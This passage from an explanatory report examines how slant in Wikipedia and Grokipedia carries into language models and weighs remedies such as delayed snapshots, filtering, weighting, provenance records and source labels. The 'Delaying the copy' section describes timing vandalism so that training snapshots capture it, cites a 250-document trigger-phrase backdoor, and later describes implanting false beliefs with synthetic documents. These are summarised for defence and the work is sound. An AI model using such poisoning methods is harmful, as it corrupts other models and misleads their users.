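Tam suspects that many studies find a left lean in chatbots because they force the chatbots to agree or disagree, which rules out a balanced answer. The formula shows how this could happen. Suppose the base model answers the question about caged eggs with "yes" 60% of the time, "no" 15%, and a summary of both sides 25%. Tuning then gives the summary a scaled reward advantage of 3 over the other two answers, which are rewarded equally. The summary rises to 87%, while "yes" falls to about 10% and "no" to about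 3%. The model now looks neutral, but "yes" is still four times as likely as "no", so a questionnaire that doesn't allow the summary would show the original leaning.

Whether that counts as a bias depends on how people use the model. Someone who asks for an overview gets one, but using the model to sort thousands of comments into good and bad forces it to choose every time.

### Where this leaves an encyclopedia's slant

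The evidence makes it likely that leanings from pretraining often survive on subjects that post-training doesn't touch. Post-training can override them if enough examples take another stance, especially in supervised fine-tuning, even when the developers weren't thinking about values.

None of these studies traces a surviving leaning to an encyclopedia. Ceron and colleagues found encyclopedias among the sources of political text, but didn't test what happens without them. The others either compared whole models or introduced leanings using text written for that purpose.

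If the general pattern holds for encyclopedia text, its slant is least likely to survive post-training on subjects like China and abortion, because many post-training examples deal with them and developers check the answers. Few if any examples deal with a subject like a regional supermarket's egg policy, so a model that learned about the policy mainly from Wikipedia would probably keep Wikipedia's account, unless it forgot the subject altogether.

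A model could also pick up a slant from another model. Developers often use one model's answers as training examples for another, and Liu and colleagues found that this passes on political preferences even when the answers are solutions to school maths problems. A leaning that one model took from an encyclopedia might therefore appear in a second model whose developers never trained it on the encyclopedia.

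## What can the choice and filtering of training text correct?

Post-training often fails to correct a slant on subjects that nobody thinks to check, so developers may do better to keep the slant out of the training text. Curation means deciding which text to use, in which version and with how much weight. Nobody seems to have trained models on differently curated copies of an encyclopedia and compared the values they learned, so the case for each remedy rests on reasoning about how it would work and on experiments with other kinds of text. Routine quality filtering isn't enough. Ceron and colleagues found nearly the same political content in web collections that developers had filtered in different ways.

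### Delaying the copy

An insult that stands for ten minutes rarely gets into a snapshot by chance, but an attacker can time an edit so that the snapshot captures it before anyone reverts it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They made no edits themselves, but estimated from the record of past edits that such an attack could have succeeded on 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Most of the other language editions they examined were more exposed, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. Limits on how fast an account can edit would keep a real attacker well below these figures. However, Souly and colleagues needed only about 250 documents to plant a response to a trigger phrase in a model.

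Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. The first is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker has to keep a bad edit in place for longer. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so spreading the copying over 24 hours would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of articles. The second is to hold each copy for a day and apply any reverts that trusted editors make in that time before publishing it. On English Wikipedia, extending the delay from five minutes to a day would cut the share of bad edits that remain in the published copy from 50% to 10%. The extra day would make almost no difference to developers, considering that Olmo 3's encyclopedia text was two and a half years old.

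Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. There seems to be no public record of Wikimedia adopting either defence, though it may have done so without announcing it. (The same team warned the maintainers of ten image collections about a different attack, and six of those collections now publish the checks it recommended.)

A developer could filter out short-lived edits without waiting for Wikimedia. The largest snapshots include every past version of each article, so the developer could train on the latest version that stood for at least 30 days. This would rule out nearly all vandalism and many edit wars, but it would require processing a far larger file, and busy articles would rarely have a version that lasted that long. The articles on American politics that Greenstein and Zhu studied averaged 1,924 revisions in at most eleven and a half years, or about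 one every two days. For such pages, the developer would have to apply the rule to individual sentences.

None of these measures helps against lasting slant. The Croatian edition called Jasenovac a "collection and labor camp" for three years, longer than any reasonable waiting period. In a captured edition, a waiting period could even make the slant worse. If administrators revert an honest correction within the hour, the rule discards the correction as vandalism and keeps the administrators' version as settled text. The one-day delay has the same weakness, because the administrators were the trusted editors in the Croatian edition.

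Choosing a snapshot by its date can remove lasting slant, but only if somebody knows when the slant began. A developer could take Croatian articles on the Second World War from before the takeover, losing a decade of newer research, or from after the repairs. A developer training a model in 2018 would have had only the first option, and would have needed to follow Balkan news sites or complaints on Meta-Wiki to know it was necessary.

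### Removing the text

A developer could also drop slanted articles altogether. The best evidence that dropping text can help comes from an experiment on stereotypes and toxic language. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, trained small models similar to BERT on about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. They measured how often each model preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. About 3.4% of the sentences in the training text were toxic or hateful, and the researchers tried several ways of dealing with them:

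- Dropping these sentences reduced bias significantly and made the model slightly worse at language.
- Dropping the same number of harmless sentences made the model worse by a similar amount, but reduced bias less.
- Having Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the toxic sentences politely, with the same meaning, made the model slightly better at language but barely reduced bias.

The comparison with harmless sentences shows that the content of the deleted text mattered, not just the amount. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewriting did so little because it introduced Llama's own style and biases. It may also have done little because the stereotypes were part of the meaning Llama was told to preserve. If so, rewriting a slanted encyclopedia article in a more neutral tone would fail for the same reason. For example, if a reworded article on Jasenovac kept the deniers' estimates, a model trained on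 it would still learn them.

A different kind of rewriting, in which a model randomly swapped references to race and gender throughout the text, reduced bias substantially and improved language performance slightly. The method suits stereotypes because "the nurse said he was tired" is as plausible as "the nurse said she was tired", but swapping Croatians and Serbs, or Hungary and Wallachia, in historical text would produce false statements.

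These results may not carry over to encyclopedias. Software can recognise a slur, but a slanted encyclopedia sentence may contain only accurate, neutrally worded facts. The models were also tiny, and the researchers say that promising methods need checking on larger ones. Because the models were so small, each run took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, so a similar test with encyclopedia articles would be feasible.

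### What removal costs

Down-weighting is a milder form of removal, in which training goes through a text less often. If an article supplies a fraction *f* of the training text on its subject, and the developer multiplies its weight by *w*, the new fraction is

$$f'=\frac{wf}{wf+1-f}.$$

The village politician's article supplied 60% of the text about that person. Halving its weight lowers this share to 43% (0.3/0.7), and cutting it to a tenth lowers the share to 13%. Removing the article lowers the share to zero but leaves the model with less than half as much text about the politician. For a president whose article supplies 0.1% of the relevant text, none of these changes would be noticeable. Down-weighting therefore has the most effect when the article supplies most of the text about its subject. The model also loses the most knowledge in those cases, as Kandpal and colleagues' deletion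 experiment suggests.

Removing a whole edition is even cruder. Excluding the Croatian Wikipedia would remove its articles on chemistry and football along with those on Jasenovac. Ruwiki is easier to filter because the Russian Wikipedia, from which it was copied, still exists. A developer could compare the two and drop the 1.75% of articles that Ruwiki's editors changed. The rest would add nothing to the Russian Wikipedia.

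Deleting an article from the snapshot also leaves its copies and translations in the web crawl, where nothing labels them as Wikipedia.

### Who decides what is contested?

*What did Elon change?* collected 3,152 article titles from the category of controversial topics that English Wikipedia's editors maintain. Filtering out all of these articles would remove only about 0.04% of the edition's articles. A developer who distrusts the editors' judgment could instead identify controversial articles by counting mutual reverts. Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues used this method and classified fewer than 1% of articles as seriously controversial.

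Both methods find articles that people argue about, which aren't always the slanted ones. A filter based on conflict could therefore remove pages that opponents have examined closely and keep pages that one side controls. It would remove "Gaza genocide", even though people on several sides have argued over it line by line. It might have kept Croatian Wikipedia's article on Jasenovac, because administrators had blocked many of the people who would have disputed it.

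A classifier that scores the text itself avoids this problem but has its own errors. Ceron and colleagues used one that mislabelled about a fifth of neutral news articles, mostly as left-leaning. A filter that deleted everything with a political label would therefore delete many neutral articles, probably on some subjects more than others. Carlini and colleagues quote an earlier warning that filters can "censor and erase marginalized experiences". For example, a filter that looks for slurs may delete an article about the people those slurs target.

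Removing everything contested also raises a political objection. Baidu Baike has no article on the June Fourth Movement, and a developer who deleted every disputed article would leave the same gap for a different reason. Removal is easier to justify when historians largely agree and an edition departs from them, as with Jasenovac, but few developers employ experts on the Balkans who could make that judgment.

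### Adding other editions

Developers can also leave slanted text in place and add other text to counter it. Trhlik and colleagues tested a simple version of this by adding, for every sentence with a gendered word, a copy with the gender reversed, which made the training text about 59% longer. Bias clearly fell. The model learned some aspects of language more slowly, but nearly caught up with longer training. Adding the same number of duplicated random sentences slowed learning just as much but reduced bias only a little, so the drop in bias came more from the gender balance than from the extra text.

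With encyclopedias, the obvious text to add is more language editions. Because the editions differ so much in size, developers of multilingual models often give small languages extra weight by sampling language *i* with probability

$$p_i=\frac{n_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j n_j^{\alpha}},$$

where $n_i$ is the amount of text in the language and α is a number between 0 and 1. Take only the English and Hindi Wikipedias, and use their article counts (7,274,229 and 172,538) as a rough measure of their text. With α = 1, each edition gets its natural share, which is 2.3% for Hindi. With α = 0.5, Hindi gets 13%, and training goes through a Hindi article about 6.5 times as often as an English one. With α = 0, the two editions get equal shares, but a Hindi article comes up 42 times as often, which is far more repetition than is useful.

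Giving an edition extra weight also amplifies its faults. If a developer had given the Croatian edition more weight in 2019, the model would have seen the captured edition's version of Jasenovac more often. The formula would also count Cebuano as a large edition because of its 6.1 million articles, most of them computer-generated, so a developer needs to clean the editions before balancing them. Carlini and colleagues found that small editions are also often easier to attack through snapshots.

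Other language editions mainly add missing facts, such as the Soviet deportations from Bessarabia, which the Russian article barely mentions. The model may still not mention them when it answers in Russian, because the patterns it learns are partly specific to each language.

### Several accounts in one document

Adding editions puts rival accounts into the training text, but as separate documents that don't refer to each other. A developer could instead write documents that report each account and attribute it. Sanger's plan for competing Wikipedia articles would supply some of the source text. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* gives the example of separate "pro-life" and "pro-choice" entries on a subject related to abortion.

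Creanga and colleagues told a language model to attribute claims and leave the dispute unresolved, and it produced fairly balanced summaries of this kind. They distinguish disagreements of interpretation from contradictions of fact. Whether a war was justified is a matter of interpretation, and both views can be defensible. If one source gives 15,000 casualties and another 1,500, at least one of them is wrong, and a summary that gives a figure in between misreports both. It should report the discrepancy without implying that the two figures are equally well supported.

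This last condition is the hard one to meet, because somebody has to decide which disputes deserve two accounts and how much room each gets, which reopens the argument over due weight. On Jasenovac, a document that gave deniers and historians a paragraph each would repeat what the captured edition did. Using a model to write the documents adds the risk that it will fail to attribute statements correctly, as Gemini 1.5 Flash did with the remark about Kharkiv. Nobody has yet tested whether pretraining on such documents makes a model more likely to present both sides.

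### Is Grokipedia a useful second opinion?

Adding Grokipedia to the training text, or using it instead of Wikipedia, might not reduce bias, although Elon Musk presented it as a cure for Wikipedia's bias. In *Grokipedia*, Yasseri (2025) predicted shortly before the launch that the encyclopedia would be at least as biased as Wikipedia, because Grok had learned from the web, including Wikipedia.

Much of Grokipedia closely follows Wikipedia, so it doesn't offer a second opinion. The 56% of its launch articles that carry Wikipedia's licence have an average similarity of 0.90 to the originals, on a scale where 1 means the same content, and the others average 0.77. Even some articles without the licence repeat Wikipedia word for word. *What did Elon change?* found one on an Indian power station that reproduced a Wikipedia typing error, "Commissioned on 1996". PolitiFact found that the article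 "Monday" was a 96% match with Wikipedia's but lacked its 22 references. The missing references are bad for readers but make little difference in training, since text extraction would usually remove them anyway.

*How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) compared 17,790 pairs of articles and found that they fell into two groups, one in which the articles closely matched and one in which they clearly differed. Grokipedia's articles averaged 21 references per thousand words, compared with 35 in Wikipedia's. In the second group, Grokipedia's news sources were further to the right than Wikipedia's but still leaned left overall.

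Grokipedia's sources are also worse on average. At launch, 5.5% of its articles cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.6% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. Judging sources by Wikipedia's own list favours Wikipedia, and one of the study's two authors works part-time for Wikimedia's data-supply business. But Wikipedia also did better on ratings from outside Wikipedia, with 27.4% of its citations going to higher-quality sites, compared with 21.3% of Grokipedia's.

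Two newer studies looked at how Grokipedia treats politicians. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four language models rate articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world. The models rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles as biased and 29.7% of the Wikipedia ones. Grokipedia was especially favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favourable to those from socially liberal ones, whom Wikipedia favoured. The percentages depend heavily on which model did the rating, since Claude rated only 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek 86.9%. The ranking of the two encyclopedias is more reliable, because all four models, including Grok, which wrote Grokipedia, found more bias in Grokipedia.

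Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used a classifier to estimate whether the author of each sentence in a biography supports conservatives or liberals. For instance, both encyclopedias report that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a law against most abortions, but Grokipedia's sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate". For 1,022 politicians, they compared the results with an ideology score based on votes in Congress, which runs from about −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). The difference between Grokipedia's lean and Wikipedia's is roughly

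$$\text{shift}=0.067+0.227x,$$

where *x* is the politician's score and a positive shift is to the right. A conservative at 0.5 gets a shift of 0.18 to the right, a moderate liberal at −0.3 gets almost none, and a strong liberal at −0.6 gets 0.07 to the left. Grokipedia therefore exaggerates the differences between politicians more than it favours one party. The classifier can't distinguish describing a politician's views from sharing them, so some of the shift may come from Grokipedia's fuller descriptions. It was about the same, though, where the two articles were similar in length.

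This result is evidence that adding Grokipedia would not balance Wikipedia. As the politicians become more conservative, the apparent lean of their biographies rises at a rate of 0.210 in Wikipedia and 0.437 in Grokipedia. In an equal mixture, the rate would be about 0.32, which is about 50% higher than in Wikipedia alone, so the mixture would be more polarised than Wikipedia.

Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, credits Grokipedia with finding details in obscure parts of the web, a clear advantage that could help with subjects Wikipedia covers thinly. But at launch it mostly covered popular subjects. It had about 12% as many articles as English Wikipedia, but the Wikipedia pages on the same subjects drew 69% of that edition's views. Grokipedia has since grown to over 6 million articles.

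Grokipedia's text can also become outdated without warning. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found no changes to its articles between 24 April and early August. Even the article on SpaceX didn't mention the company's stock market launch in June. By the end of September, Grok was rechecking some articles and processing suggestions again, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026).

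Chatbots already look up Grokipedia while answering questions. An analysis that DiResta and Robertson cite counted about 356,000 citations of it in AI systems' answers by March 2026, mostly from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million of Wikipedia. These citations aren't evidence that anyone has trained a model on Grokipedia, but a developer could do so by accident through a web crawl, as with Ruwiki.

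### The Night Attack under each remedy

The table uses Vlad the Impaler's 1462 attack on the Ottoman camp to show how differently these remedies work. The Romanian article describes a victory, while the Turkish one describes a failed assassination. In 2020, the Romanian article portrayed Vlad as a "valiant defender", but the other wording in the table is invented.

| Remedy | What the model would read |
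|---|---|
| None | "Vlad, a valiant defender, defeated the sultan's army." "Vlad tried to kill the sultan and failed." A joke about vampires that stood for ten minutes. |
| A delayed copy, or only text that has stood for 30 days | Both accounts, without the joke |
| Removing both articles | Neither account, but plenty of novels, film reviews and tourist sites about Dracula |
| Halving the Romanian article's weight | Both accounts, with the Romanian one half as often |
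| Rewriting in a neutral tone | "Vlad defeated the sultan's army." "Vlad tried to kill the sultan and failed." |
| Adding the English edition | Both accounts and a third |
| One document with both accounts | "Romanian historians describe the attack as a victory. Turkish historians describe it as a failed attempt to kill the sultan." |
| Adding Grokipedia | Both accounts, and either a near-copy of the English article or a longer version in Grok's words |

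Suppose the Romanian account, which calls the attack a victory, appears in the training text three times as often as the account that calls it a failure. A model that learns these proportions calls the attack a victory 75% of the time. Halving the weight of the Romanian account lowers this to 60%, and cutting it to a third lowers it to 50%. But a model at 50% may still answer every user confidently, telling half of them that the attack was a victory and the other half that it was a failure. Only the document with both accounts teaches the model that historians disagree.

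A language model's scores would be a poor guide to which article needs treatment. Creanga and colleagues had a model score how far each article favoured the Romanian side, and it gave the 2024 Romanian article 72 out of 100 and the Turkish one 65. A developer relying on those scores would have treated the two almost alike, although one describes a victory and the other a failure.

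## What can records of where text came from correct?

A developer who wants to halve the weight of the Romanian article on the Night Attack first has to find it in the training set, along with any copies and translations. Training sets often lack the information needed to do this. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how well models judge sources, points out that models usually learn from documents without metadata, so they can tell sources apart mainly by style. A provenance record would store where a passage came from, who changed it and which version the developer used.

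### A record for one sentence

The earlier sentence about the supermarket was "In 2016 the chain pledged to sell only cage-free eggs by 2025, but campaigners have criticised its slow progress." A useful record for it might look like this, with invented values.

| Field | Record | Where Wikimedia publishes it | Ordinary training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edition and article | English Wikipedia, the supermarket's article | everywhere | usually kept |
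| Version copied | revision 1,331,004,417, 1 April 2026 | page history, data feeds | usually dropped |
| Edit that added the sentence | revision 1,329,870,052, 3 March 2026 | page history, by comparing versions | dropped |
| Citations | the company's 2016 press release | footnotes, data feeds | usually dropped |
| Dispute tags | "citation needed" after "slow progress" | article, data feeds (as a count) | usually dropped |
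| Protection | new accounts can't edit until 1 May | article, data feeds | dropped |
| Later history | reverted 9 April for lack of a source, restored 2 May with a newspaper report | page history | too late for the snapshot |

Wikimedia already publishes all of this, so the main problem is that developers throw it away. Two rows would take some work, though.

The data feeds describe the latest edit to an article, which is often not the edit that added the text a developer wants to trace. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's data-supply business, gives a sample record for the article "2024 Summer Olympics". The article has 214,211 characters, but the editor listed in the record had just simplified one cell of a summary panel. To learn who wrote a particular sentence, a developer has to search the page history for the version where it first appeared.

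The later history also changes. The criticism of the supermarket had no source on 1 April but had one a month later, so a developer needs to check again before each training run. The developer also needs to read the reasons for the edits. Johnson and colleagues give the example of an editor who deletes a controversy from an article, which looks like censorship until the talk page shows that the editor was moving it to its own article.

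### What Wikimedia supplies to AI companies

Wikimedia Enterprise offers whole editions as snapshots, single articles on request, and a live stream of edits. It supplies the text with what it calls credibility signals, such as an article's protection status, the editor's experience, and a score for how likely other editors are to revert the latest edit. Its *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* also describes counts of "citation needed" tags and neutrality warnings, and a mark on new articles that nobody has reviewed. Its *Parsing Wikipedia References with Quality Scoring Models* describes a structured version of articles that ties citations to the paragraph they support, with separate scores for missing and unreliable references.

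A developer could use these signals to hold back unreviewed articles, or to keep the neutrality warnings that extraction normally strips out. The scores are less suitable for finding slant. The small tidying edit to the Olympics article got a 72% chance of being reverted, though a false alarm like that would do a developer little harm. But in a captured edition like the Croatian one, even accurate revert predictions would mark honest corrections as risky. The score for unreliable references has a similar weakness because it draws on how well citations to a website survive later editing. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* warns that the signals are not filters or judgements of good and bad edits.

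Records of where text came from also cover the large editions best. When Wikimedia introduced the tag counts, it had them only for English. In *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia*, D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2024) used editing activity to predict which cited websites were reliable. Their model scored about 0.80 out of 1 for English and other languages with plenty of data, but they found that score hard to maintain in smaller editions, which also have fewer editors to notice a bad source.

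Several large AI companies have signed up for Wikimedia Enterprise. Its *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity for the first time, alongside Google, Pleias and a few smaller firms. A later list of ten companies on the Wikimedia Enterprise front page adds Firecrawl, which collects web pages for AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are on neither list, but they may still have trained on Wikipedia, because anyone with a free account can download up to 30 full projects a month, and companies can also copy the pages directly. *Mining the commons* says AI companies scraped Wikipedia aggressively when they could have used its existing feeds, until Jimmy Wales publicly urged them in November 2025 to stop and pay.

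Little is known about how the partners use the feeds in training. The January announcement mentions "their platforms", which could mean search results and chatbot lookups as easily as pretraining. One of the few documented uses in training is indirect and involves NVIDIA, which is on neither list. Its quiz questions drew on the snapshots through FineWiki. No developer seems to have reported choosing or weighting pretraining text by the credibility signals.

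### Removing a suspect edit

If arbitrators ban an editor for organised manipulation, a developer with records of who wrote each sentence could list that editor's text, find which passages are in the training set, and review them before the next training run. This would help with slanted text that remains after its author is banned. Deleting everything the editor wrote would be a mistake, because some of it may be correct and well sourced.

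The records also have to be copied along with the text, and mirror sites and translations may leave them out. Text that models have generated from an article is easier to deal with, if its makers keep the article's revision number. If every text in the SYNTH dataset carried the revision number of its source article, a developer who found a serious fault in an article could remove everything based on it at once, rather than guess which texts came from it.

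None of this changes a model that has already learned the passage. The sure way to undo the effect is to retrain the model without the passage, which few developers would do over one article. They might first want to know whether the passage had any effect, but TrackStar is unreliable for single passages and MAGIC takes too much compute to use on a large model.

Telling a model that its training text was false doesn't help much either. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents for each of 24 false claims, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F. They then told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. For most kinds of claim, it still gave the false answer nearly as often as before. The warning worked better on claims that contradicted basic science.

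Further training on documents that state the correct version might work better, since documents implanted the false claims. A false claim typically took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. A true correction that agrees with what else the model has learned may need fewer documents, but Slocum and colleagues didn't test that.

Records of who wrote what can also put people at risk. If a training set labeled every sentence with a username, a government could easily collect everything a person had written about politics. The usernames are already public on Wikipedia, but Wikipedia can hide one later, and nobody can recall a dataset that thousands of people have downloaded. A record should therefore hold the revision number instead of the username. Anyone who needs the name can still use the number to look it up, unless Wikipedia has since hidden it.

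### What outsiders can check

Companies that offer general-purpose models in the European Union must publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, they report the total amount of text only in broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. For pages they collected with their own crawlers, they list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, though small companies can list fewer.

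An encyclopedia can easily fall below the 3% threshold. English Wikipedia was far below it in Soofi S, whose developers used mostly public datasets, so a company with a similar mixture could describe Wikipedia in general terms along with other small sources. If the company did its own crawl of Wikipedia, the domain should appear in the list. The summary can confirm that a model trained on Wikipedia, which few people doubted, but it wouldn't show which snapshot the company used, how many times the model trained on it, or how much of it was in Croatian.

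Open training data allow much better checks. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* could identify the sources of political text in OLMo 2's pretraining data because that data includes web addresses. It couldn't do the same for the Pile, whose metadata has no source domains. Even with addresses, a copied Wikipedia article counts towards the site that copied it.

A company could describe its Wikipedia training text in much more detail without publishing it. It could list the ten-digit revision number of the version it used for each of English Wikipedia's 7.3 million articles, in a file of roughly 80 megabytes. Outsiders could then look up nearly all the exact wording in Wikipedia's public history and see, for instance, whether the model was trained on the version of the "Gaza genocide" article from before or after a change to its opening.

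### Sources a user can see

For models with open training data, a user can sometimes look for the source of an answer. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its own models, searches trillions of tokens of training data in a few seconds for long stretches of text that match the answer word for word. If a model called Jasenovac a "collection and labor camp", such a search could lead to a captured article or a copy of it.

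A match shows that the words were in the training data, but the model may have learned them from another page or put them together itself. Paraphrases don't match. The method is weakest for omissions, because an answer about Bessarabia that leaves out the deportations contains no words that would lead a user to the Russian article.

Chatbots that look up pages while answering can cite them more easily, and Wikimedia wants courts to require it. On 29 October 2026, it asked a federal judge in New York for permission to file a brief in the copyright case that *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Rijo's *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (2026), Wikimedia argues that training on copied text was probably fair use, but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. Under that argument,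 a chatbot reproducing Wikipedia pages would have to follow Wikipedia's licence, which requires credit and the same open terms for reused material. The judge had not decided whether to accept the brief when Rijo wrote. Even if the court agreed with Wikimedia, a chatbot would still not have to credit the source of a view its model had absorbed in training.

A link to the live article can also mislead, because the text may have changed since the chatbot read it. Wikipedia gives every version a permanent address, so a chatbot could link to the version it used.

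Developers sometimes go further and attach a reliability rating to each fetched page. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) swapped the "high" and "low" labels on evidence without changing the evidence. In 49 of 50 comparisons, the models adjusted their confidence and their decision to search further in the direction the labels implied. Labels therefore influence models at this stage even when they are wrong, which gives influence to whoever assigns them.

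### Training a model on labelled text

Developers can put source labels into pretraining itself. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, placed a site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of training. The model could use the address but didn't have to predict it, so the loss was

$$L=-\sum_t \ln p(x_t\mid c,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

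where *c* is the label and the sum covers only the document's own tokens. They left the labels out of the last 10%, because a model that always trains with them does worse without them.

A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on documents labeled with their web addresses, did as well on ten standard tests after 160 billion tokens as an ordinarily trained model did after 240 billion. Users could also steer the model by starting a prompt with a web address. It wrote far less toxic text with Wikipedia's address, and it scored 60.9% on a common-sense test with a trivia site's address, compared with 53.6% with the address of the forum 4chan. Gao and colleagues concluded from tests with scrambled addresses that the labels mainly help by grouping documents from the same source. They had the resources for only one training run per setting, but the gain appeared at four model sizes and in three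 web collections.

These results show that a model can learn to write like Wikipedia on request, but not that it relies more on what Wikipedia's articles claim.

Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) explains this by treating an unlabelled prompt *x* as a guess about its source *j*:

$$p(\text{next}\mid x)=\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,p(\text{next}\mid x,j)$$

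Suppose that, after "The Night Attack was a", Romanian sources continue with "victory" 90% of the time and Turkish sources 10%. If a model infers from earlier hints that the writer is 80% likely to be Turkish, it gives "victory" a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.26. A model that misses the hints and treats both sources as equally likely gives it 0.5. Training with source labels made models better at learning how each source writes, but worse at inferring the source when the label was missing. In experiments with artificial languages, labels therefore helped with long prompts, which contain plenty of hints, and hurt with short ones.

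Whether a label can change how much a model believes is a separate matter, and small experiments suggest that it can. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave famous people meaningless aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on lines stating who was who. Each line began with one of two tags. Under one tag, the statement always agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the data, and under the other it never did. The researchers then introduced new aliases under both tags, with no questions to check them against. Afterwards the model answered more questions correctly about people from the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and it was larger in bigger models. (In one test, a tag the model had never seen before did better than the reliable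 one, which the researchers couldn't explain.)

*Taken out of context* (2023) supports the same conclusion. It trained models on conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two news sources, along with examples that agreed with one source more often than with the other. The models learned to give the more reliable source's answer in every condition tested.

A respectable name alone seems to have much less effect on what a model believes. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their false documents to attribute the claims to well-known institutions, invented ones or no particular source, and the model believed the claims equally in all three cases. The sources never contradicted each other, so the model could not learn which were more reliable.

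An encyclopedia's accurate articles could lead a model to give too much weight to its unreliable ones. Most of the Croatian Wikipedia's articles on chemistry and football were presumably sound during the years when its administrators controlled the page on the Jasenovac camp. If a model learned from those articles to associate the edition's label with accuracy, it might give the administrators' account of the camp more weight than the same words on an unlabelled page. More detailed labels could reduce this risk. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that a page's full address helped pretraining more than the site's name alone, so models can use details about individual pages. Nobody seems to have tried labels that include a revision's date, its dispute tags or its later reverts.
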